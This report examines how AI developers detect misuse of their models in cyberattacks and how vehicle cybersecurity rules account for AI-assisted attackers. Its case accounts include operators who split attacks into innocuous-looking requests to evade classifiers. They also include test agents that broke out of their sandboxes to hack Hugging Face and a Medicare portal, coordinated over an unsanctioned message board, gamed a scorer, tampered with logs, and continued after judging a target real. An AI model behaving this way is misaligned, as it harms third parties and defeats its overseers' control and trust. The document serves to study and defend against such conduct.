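Re-tests show what evaluators can get a model to do, but records of real use may reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search those records for harmful use. In 2025 Anthropic caught an espionage campaign this way. A year later Google's threat analysts found an automated attack system that used several companies' models, but they found it on the attacker's server.

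### An espionage campaign inside Anthropic's service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen passwords, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

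The group's agent software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude they were carrying out defensive security tests. Checking any single request would therefore have revealed little. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests per second, which no person could do by hand.

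Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in a written statement to a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of the company's automated systems triggered a human investigation. These systems include classifiers (programs trained to recognise suspicious use) and YARA rules, which search for known patterns. Graham did not say which system triggered the investigation. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims.

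Detecting misuse within two weeks is very fast by the standards of drug safety, but the attacks themselves can take only hours. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and use it to get in, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a 2026 case in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Detection after two weeks can end a campaign and protect later targets, but by then the first victims have already lost their data.

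Anthropic's evaluations had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months, according to a summary the company published on 13 November 2025. Even so, the company was struck by how quickly those abilities had appeared in real attacks. Graham said the attackers in this campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. They had built agent software that connected Claude to ordinary security tools.

### An attack system on an exposed server

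The second case comes from the November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the analysts found a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. It studied security updates for popular web applications, looked for the flaw each update repaired, then wrote and launched an attack. It was connected to several commercial models and to others that ran locally. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting a flaw without a human in the loop.

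The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not establish that the system's own exploits were used to steal it. Google also does not name the operator or give the number of victims. A note in one of the files described the system as a pilot. The server's contents are good evidence that someone had built such a system, but weaker evidence that it worked well.

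Google has not published the system's start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it ran unnoticed. The press accounts mention no alert from any of the developers whose models it used. Each developer would have seen only the requests sent to its own models.

Google's analysts had caught an earlier attack by reading the attackers' code. The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (May 2026) described a script that could bypass the second login step of a widely used administration tool. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so the analysts concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to write it. Google said its discovery may have prevented a planned mass attack. The analysts found no evidence that the attackers had used Google's own model, Gemini, and they could not identify which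 other model was responsible from the style of the code, so there was no particular model to re-test.

Anthropic has also taken longer than two weeks to end some misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and a criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks.

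| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Time from start to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Sustained activity, flagged by an automated system | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
| Login bypass, May 2026 | Google's threat analysts | A script with signs of AI authorship | Unknown, but apparently before the planned mass attack |
| Political hacker, 2026 | Anthropic | Not published | The campaign lasted a month |
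| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google's threat analysts | An exposed server | Unknown |

### The layers of monitoring

Automated classifiers check requests and replies as they pass through the service and can block some of them immediately. They are the only layer of detection fast enough to stop an attack while it is happening, and they work best when a single message is plainly harmful. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Anthropic officials say they identify malicious activity mostly by monitoring users' behaviour, and less through guardrails inside the model.

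An account's behaviour includes how much it does, which tools it connects and when it is active. GTG-1002's operators worked Chinese business hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for national holidays, which helped Anthropic attribute the campaign. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now stand out by how they orchestrate the work rather than by their technical skill. An account that coordinates many agents may therefore deserve more attention than one that asks a single expert question.

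Developers can also study use without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio system has a model extract the general subject of each conversation, leaving out personal details, then groups similar conversations and summarises each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that Clio discards groups with few conversations or users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, and has another model check the remaining summaries for private information. Such a system could show that questions about telematics firmware had tripled in a month. It would probably miss the first ten people to get a working attack on a car, because discarding small groups to protect privacy also removes rare events.

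Human investigators connect the evidence. They can compare accounts, contact a possible victim and judge whether a user's claim to be doing defensive testing is plausible. They are also the slowest and most expensive part of the system, so automated layers have to filter the cases that reach them.

Evidence from outside the developer fills some of the gaps. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed its sources as Gemini, its own research and incident response work by its Mandiant unit, so it could see evidence of some attacks from the victims as well as from the model. Bug reports are another source. Shah and Curry's public accounts of their work on carmakers' servers led to press reports naming the model that had helped them. That information would be hard to find in millions of logs. A carmaker that receives a report of a flaw could ask whether the finder used a model, and which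 version.

Developers also need to check outside reports. Two flaws in the programming language PHP received official patches in October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work then appeared online, according to Help Net Security, and security researchers had to test each one.

### The base-rate problem

Instantly flagging requests to find vulnerabilities, as Representative Seth Magaziner suggested at the December hearing, would also catch many harmless requests.

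Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so the probability that a flagged session is harmful is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, the developer needs more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts to find those ten sessions.

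Suppose a second automated check reviews each alert by looking at the whole session and the account's history. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and clears 99 per cent of the false ones, about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, few enough for two or three people to read them all. But the two stages together miss about one harmful session a day, while the detector alone missed one every ten days.

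This calculation assumes that all the false alarms are equally easy to clear in the second stage, which is unlikely. For example, 2,000 of the 10,000 might come from genuine security testers, and the second stage might be able to clear only half of those.

| | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1 per cent |
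| With a second stage | 8.9 | 100 | 8 per cent |
| With a second stage that struggles with security testers | 8.9 | 1,080 | 0.8 per cent |

A developer could instead make the detector much stricter. If it flags only one harmless session in 100,000 but catches only 20 per cent of harmful ones, it raises about 100 false alerts and 2 true ones a day. But if an attacker's campaign takes 20 sessions and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is $1-0.8^{20}$, or 99 per cent. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 through this kind of sustained activity. This approach takes time, however, and would usually miss a car thief who got everything they needed in one session.

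### Vehicle testers and car thieves

Someone who asks a model to look for flaws in a car's telematics unit may be preparing for the Pwn2Own hacking contest, working for the carmaker or planning to steal cars, and the request could be identical in all three cases. The user's stated purpose is weak evidence, since GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security testers. The same person can also both report flaws and exploit them. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

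Logs are a good record of what was attempted, including the files a user supplied, the tools an agent ran and the commands it sent, but a less reliable record of whether the attempt succeeded. Claude sometimes told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained passwords that did not work, so they had to check its claims. If a model reports that it has unlocked a car, the developer usually cannot ask the owner whether it did.

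A user's choice of targets may show intent more clearly. A tester needs only one or two cars, used with the owners' consent, to confirm an unlocking flaw, and would struggle to explain sending the same command to several hundred strangers' cars. Carmakers could tell developers which vehicles and servers their contractors are testing, so that requests aimed elsewhere would stand out.

Verifying testers' identities would reduce false alarms. In the example above, if verified testers accounted for 1,500 of the 2,000 testers' sessions and the second stage could clear those sessions immediately, false alerts would fall from 1,080 to 330 a day. The developer would still need to check some verified accounts, because thieves can steal a tester's account and testers can misuse their own.

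Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who broke into an energy company and then claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Another operator in the same loose network downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login details. The downloads could well have included carmakers' apps, and Shah and Curry have found administrator credentials in one carmaker's app. However, Anthropic's account of this network describes no attack on a car.

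### Signs of a new capability

Much misuse involves capabilities the developer already knows about. A phishing email written by a model is harmful, but it gives no reason to repeat the release tests. Monitors looking for new capabilities need to compare what they see with the model's results in those tests.

A completed attack chain is a strong reason to investigate. Suppose a model never got past the login server in release tests, but a log now shows an agent using it to get from a carmaker's public website to a command that appears to unlock a car. Evaluators should try to reproduce the attack on a test bench with the same model version and agent software. They should also count how often a person stepped in. In one of Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002, the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. If the human share of the work fell month by month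 while the model stayed the same, better agent software would be a likely cause.

Another sign is a novice succeeding at an expert's task. Anthropic says that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, so monitors cannot identify novices from the quality of their attacks. An account's history may be more useful. For example, a user might ask what a CAN bus is and soon afterwards have a working exploit for a gateway. Even then, the user may be a security expert who is new to cars. In an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, two operators were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company.

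Confirmed flaws in products are the best evidence, because the product's maker can check them. GTG-10007 used Claude to study a major security product and found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Another of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group's work is especially relevant to re-testing because the cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were already in general use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models. A developer that finds a possible ECU flaw in its logs could ask the carmaker to confirm it, which would also start the repair.

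Counts of attacks across the internet are harder to interpret. Google recorded 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the increase, but the count does not show which models attackers used, or whether defenders noticed a larger share of the exploits.

### What developers cannot see

Developers have the least visibility into harmful use of open-weight models, because classifiers and account histories cover only the developer's own service. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by an allegedly China-linked group that ran open-weight models in other organisations' cloud systems, beyond the reach of commercial monitoring. Evidence of such use has to come from victims, cloud companies and threat analysts. For connected cars, much of the detection therefore falls to the carmaker, whose servers record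 incoming commands regardless of which model wrote them.

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their prompts and replies. Classifiers can still check that traffic as it arrives, but investigators cannot search it later. If they learn in November what an attack looks like, they cannot check whether it also happened in September. Carmakers and their suppliers have good reason to want such contracts, since they may give the model unreleased ECU software.

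An attacker can also use several developers' services, as happened with exploit_agent. One company may see a request to explain some server code and another a request to write a login script, and neither request looks alarming. Anthropic shared technical details of GTG-1002 with other developers under threat-sharing agreements, and Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between developers and the government. Sharing helps most after someone has recognised an attack, and less with detecting it in the first place, unless companies also share weaker suspicions, which would expose more innocent users.

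Developers can also misread the logs of a stolen account, because the activity appears to belong to the legitimate customer. The customer may notice the misuse before the developer does, because of an unexpected bill. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges from stolen access to cloud systems and AI models sometimes passed $100,000 in a day.

Monitoring for malicious users also needs different signals from monitoring for agents that attack without being told to.

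### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and may not expect anyone else to read it. In the base-rate example, employees would look at about 3.65 million harmless sessions a year if they read every alert from the detector alone. This would affect security researchers more than other users, because they would trigger far more alerts. The researchers' conversations may contain details of flaws that carmakers have not yet repaired, so a large store of logs would be worth stealing.

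The usual reply to privacy concerns is that software can do most of the reading. The second review stage would reduce the number of harmless sessions employees see to about 36,500 a year, a hundredth of the number without it, so a better filter protects privacy as well as saving money. Developers can also delete unflagged logs after a fixed period, record which employees open a conversation, and use summaries like Clio's to study general trends.

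This reply is persuasive for automated checks with narrow rules, but summaries have their own risks. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages of filtering if the stages fail in the same way, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. Anthropic says it regularly audits these protections. Outside auditors could test them by planting invented personal details in artificial conversations and checking whether any appear in the summaries. Such tests would be even more important if regulators gained access to the results.

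## The AI agent intrusions of summer 2026 and how late they were noticed

To detect misuse, AI developers mainly monitor their customers. In 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations while their developers were training or testing them, with no customer involved. None of the victims described here was a carmaker, but the incidents are relevant to connected cars because they show how long an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed, even when the developer has the records.

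### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. The models, acting as agents, left their test environments and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They expected to find material there that would help with their tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

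Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

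*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service, which they took offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

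OpenAI's detection tools had therefore worked at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put the evidence together. OpenAI took 55 days from the first sign in May to link its agents to the attack.

An outside investigation could reveal little about those 55 days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, with a contributor from Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened.

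### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental, internal-only model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in and retrieved internal files and unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

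Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. (The total is 84 if one counts from the US date.)

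The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". Even so, its first report appears to have been wrong. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but its later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. A prompt first report,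 with corrections to follow, would have been more useful to Services Australia.

The government's first assessment also needed revision. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the agents' contacts with three other public bodies "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

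### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Its models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

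The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one. But the company found all three incidents within two days of starting a full search. Much of the delay arose because nobody had looked for this kind of event.

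Jose and Thomas report that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems, but they give no dates from which to calculate the delays.

### Where the time went

| Incident | Agents got in | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Developer told the affected party | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
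| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one | 30 July |

In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A legal deadline that starts when the developer finds out would not have shortened that period. Under the 15-day limit that applies to US drug makers, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 27 August, still 69 days after the intrusion. Anthropic took only three days to notify the organisations, but by then at least 12 weeks had passed since the earliest incident.

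Faster detection would therefore save more time than a stricter deadline. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He said that, as a result, OpenAI had told New South Wales about another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours.

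Hugging Face's decision to publish also contributed to the other discoveries. Its announcement and its help with the investigation let OpenAI identify the agents as the attackers. OpenAI then reviewed its old runs and found the Medicare intrusion, while Anthropic reviewed its own and found three more intrusions. OpenAI's alert of 19 July might eventually have led to the same discoveries anyway. Regulators cannot count on victims to notice intrusions, because only Hugging Face did among the victims whose response is known.

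### Ability, willingness and access

At Hugging Face, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws, an ability Claude Mythos Preview had already shown in April. Their coordination was newer. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the independent investigation. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

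One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available. One of its agents repeated an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face production server. That is close to a capability finding for a released model, but the agent had reduced safeguards and may have learned the method from the message board. The result therefore does not show that a customer could have got the public version to do the same.

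In Anthropic's incidents, the main novelty was access to real systems. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Their willingness to continue varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning first called this unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
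- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Marles called the impact of the Medicare intrusion "relatively minor", but it is the clearest evidence of willingness to hack, because the agent had only been asked to look up a statistic. In ExploitGym and Anthropic's exercises, the models were told to attack something, so their error was partly in the choice of target. An agent asked how many cars of a certain make have a faulty ECU could face the same situation as the Medicare agent if the maker's server blocked its request.

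A single incident shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it does. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI measured the frequency in tests where every target was simulated. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, which nobody had requested, on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers for Astra were switched off.

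The 29.2 per cent measures Astra's propensity to attack under those conditions and does not predict how often customers' agents will attack strangers. A simulation could also make the rate too high or too low. Mythos 5 went ahead once it had decided that nothing was real, so a model that suspects a simulation might attack more readily than it would outside one. Another model might behave better because it suspects a test. Still, the newer model attacked more than four times as often as the older one, which is a reason to doubt that models will become less willing to go outside the task as they improve.

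### Safety failure or badly configured test

Some experts regard the incidents as a serious warning about the models themselves. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that the Medicare breach appeared to be "a significant escalation in seriousness" from other recent incidents. OpenAI accepts part of this view in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

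Others thought the systems were carrying out the tasks they had been given in tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they were offline.

That explanation fits most of Anthropic's runs, but not the one in which Opus 4.7 continued attacking targets it had identified as real. It is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. Greenblatt says they worked for days on ways to trick the benchmark's scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. A badly secured test environment can explain how they reached other systems, but not why they tried to hide what they had done. The Medicare agent was not in a hacking exercise that it could have misunderstood, and it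 had met repeated refusals.

The disagreement affects what a developer has to fix. A developer can correct a faulty test environment once, but a tendency learned in training may stay with the model after release. OpenAI says that the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack had been trained to be highly persistent, and that the agents that built July's message board were trained while an earlier board was in use. Training may therefore have rewarded the behaviour, but the timing alone does not prove it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

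### Monitoring before release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack or the one that entered the Medicare portal, so monitoring that begins when a model goes on sale would have covered neither. Such monitoring would have covered customers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not OpenAI's internal tests of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. If so, some of their most capable agents were running with weaker safeguards than those products. Even when a test requires those safeguards to be off, developers can use a separate system to monitor the agents' connections and stop the run if needed. Surveillance should therefore begin when a model first receives tools that could affect outside systems, even if that is during training.

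Developers also need an accurate list of the versions they are running. OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the internal model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A regulator who ordered a model's withdrawal would need to know about every version still in use.

Carmakers could give AI developers a security contact who answers at any hour, since an agent with access to a carmaker's servers might be able to unlock cars while an emailed warning waits for the next daily inbox check. Australia said in November 2026 that it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

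Developers could investigate these intrusions months later only because they had kept the records. They can also search the records of released models. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the parliamentary committee that after the Hugging Face attack the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. If an agent were found to have entered a carmaker's servers, every developer could search its own logs for the addresses of those servers.

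## Vehicle cybersecurity rules and how they track new attackers

AI developers can restrict a model or search its logs, but only carmakers and their suppliers can repair a car. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) already requires carmakers to watch for new threats to the cars they have sold. The regulation makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of vehicle.

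### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

A national authority has to certify a carmaker's cyber security management system, meaning the people, responsibilities and processes that deal with cyber threats, before it approves a type of vehicle. The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) limits the certificate to three years and lets the authority check at any time that the company still meets the conditions. For each vehicle type, the authority also reviews the maker's risk assessment and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

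The management system must cover the period after production, which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in use. During that time, the maker must keep its risk assessment current, monitor registered vehicles for attacks and vulnerabilities, and check whether its protections still work against new threats. If a threat needs a response, the maker must respond "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, the maker must report the results of its monitoring and confirm that its protections are still effective. If they are not, the authority can demand a remedy. It can also withdraw the certificate for poor reporting or a poor response, and the maker may then lose its vehicle approvals.

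R155 also covers carmakers' servers. Its list of threats begins with attacks through them, including abuse by staff and unauthorised access over the internet. The risk assessment of a car approved under R155 should therefore cover attacks like those on Kia's dealer website and Subaru's staff portal, even though the cars worked as designed.

In the EU, R155 has applied to new types of mass-produced car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. If a type approved before July 2024 could not have been developed under a certified system, its maker could instead show that it had considered cybersecurity adequately. Many older cars on the road never needed this approval. A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires makers to have a similar management system for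 software updates.

### Recalls in the United States

The United States is not a signatory to R155, as Resillion's *What is UN 155?* notes. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance. NHTSA's binding powers concern safety defects. A maker that finds such a defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the cars for free, as Fiat Chrysler did after the Jeep demonstration. The agency can also investigate a suspected defect itself and order a recall.

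These powers are strong, but they apply only when a defect affects safety. In 2023, a group of state attorneys general asked for a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars that thieves could easily start, and NHTSA replied that it had not found a safety defect. A recall might therefore follow from a finding that an AI model can disable a car's brakes, but perhaps not from a finding that it can unlock a million cars.

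### How carmakers rate an attacker

Carmakers can use the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence that they meet R155. Under the standard, a carmaker identifies ways to attack a vehicle, rates how feasible each one is, and combines that rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The carmaker then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The most detailed adds points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the points, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives matching values. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

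Suppose an expert needs up to six months to develop a remote attack on a telematics unit, using public information and ordinary equipment. Suppose AI then lets a proficient person, one level below an expert, develop the same attack within a week.

| Factor | Points in the standard | Expert without AI | Proficient person with AI (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
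| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **24 (low)** | **5 (high)** |

The time and expertise in the last column are assumptions chosen to show how the rating works, not measurements of what any AI model can do.

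If the attack would cause major harm, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 2 for low feasibility and 4 for high. A carmaker could reasonably have accepted a risk of 2 but would find it hard to justify accepting a 4. A finding about an AI model's capabilities can therefore make a car's approved risk assessment out of date, even though the car has not changed.

Most of the fall in the total comes from the shorter time. If AI cut the time to a week but the work still required an expert, the total would be 8, which is also high feasibility. If AI let a proficient person do the work but it still took six months, the total would be 21 and the rating would remain low. Even if a complete beginner could do it in six months, the total would be 18, or medium. On this scale, a model that makes experts much faster raises feasibility more than one that lets less skilled people do the same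 work slowly.

The steps on the time scale are also very uneven. Cutting an attack from five weeks to four lowers its score by 13 points, enough to move the example's rating from low to high, while cutting it from six months to five weeks doesn't change the score. A carmaker therefore can't update the rating if an evaluator reports only that a model doubles an expert's speed.

AI would make less difference to attacks that require special hardware and difficult access to the car. If the example also needed bespoke equipment and a difficult window of opportunity, AI would lower its total from 40 to 21, which is still low feasibility. Remote attacks, which can also reach many cars, are therefore the ones to re-rate first.

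When researchers publish an attack, its feasibility rating can already change even if the car stays the same. Breier and Hou explain that the standard rates elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating. In one of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check that an ECU makes on its own software. They give this attack 27 points for the first person to develop it and 11 for someone who has the published method and unlimited access to the part, which raises the feasibility from very low to high. Breier and Hou derived these reference values from published attacks, and other analysts might choose different ones. But the values suggest how much a model might matter if it could work out such a method itself, because its users could skip most of the research even if no one had published the method.

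The standard's two other methods would not reflect the change, because neither scores the attacker's time or expertise. One rates attacks by route alone, so every attack over a network is rated highly feasible and every attack that needs physical access is rated very low. The other uses the part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that covers the route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether the victim has to do something. The route-based method is at least cautious about remote attacks, since it assumes a capable attacker from the start, but it can be badly wrong about physical ones. Breier and Hou point out that it gives the same rating to an open debugging port and a well-protected security chip.

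A capability finding may therefore change one carmaker's risk assessment but not another's, even if their cars are equally vulnerable. The points method also depends heavily on judgement. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who found that it gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

### Whether makers have to notice

R155 does not mention AI-assisted attackers, but it defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, which is broad enough to include them. A maker also has to assess whether its protections remain effective "in the light of new cyber threats". A public demonstration of a model breaking into telematics units would very likely count as a new threat.

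The Italian approval authority's audit criteria support this reading. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), which draws on a UN interpretation document, requires processes for identifying whether the risks to a vehicle type have changed. A maker fails if it treats risk assessment as a one-off activity, or if it assumes that its security is adequate because it has had no known problems so far. The second criterion is especially relevant to capability findings, which by definition come before any harm.

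Enforcement is looser than these criteria suggest. Italian auditors score each requirement 0, 1 or 2, and a carmaker passes if it averages at least 1.7 with no zeros, so it can pass with only a 1 for keeping its risk assessment current. Auditors return at least once a year, but they check whether the carmaker has a process for updating its assessments, which is easier to establish than whether it noticed a particular AI model in time.

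The timing of reports is a larger weakness. A maker must notify the authority when it modifies a vehicle type in a way that affects its cybersecurity, but the release of a new AI model doesn't trigger this duty because the vehicle hasn't changed. The maker could mention the model in its next annual report. R155 calls for more frequent reports "if relevant" but doesn't define when they are relevant. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow almost sixfold between annual reports.

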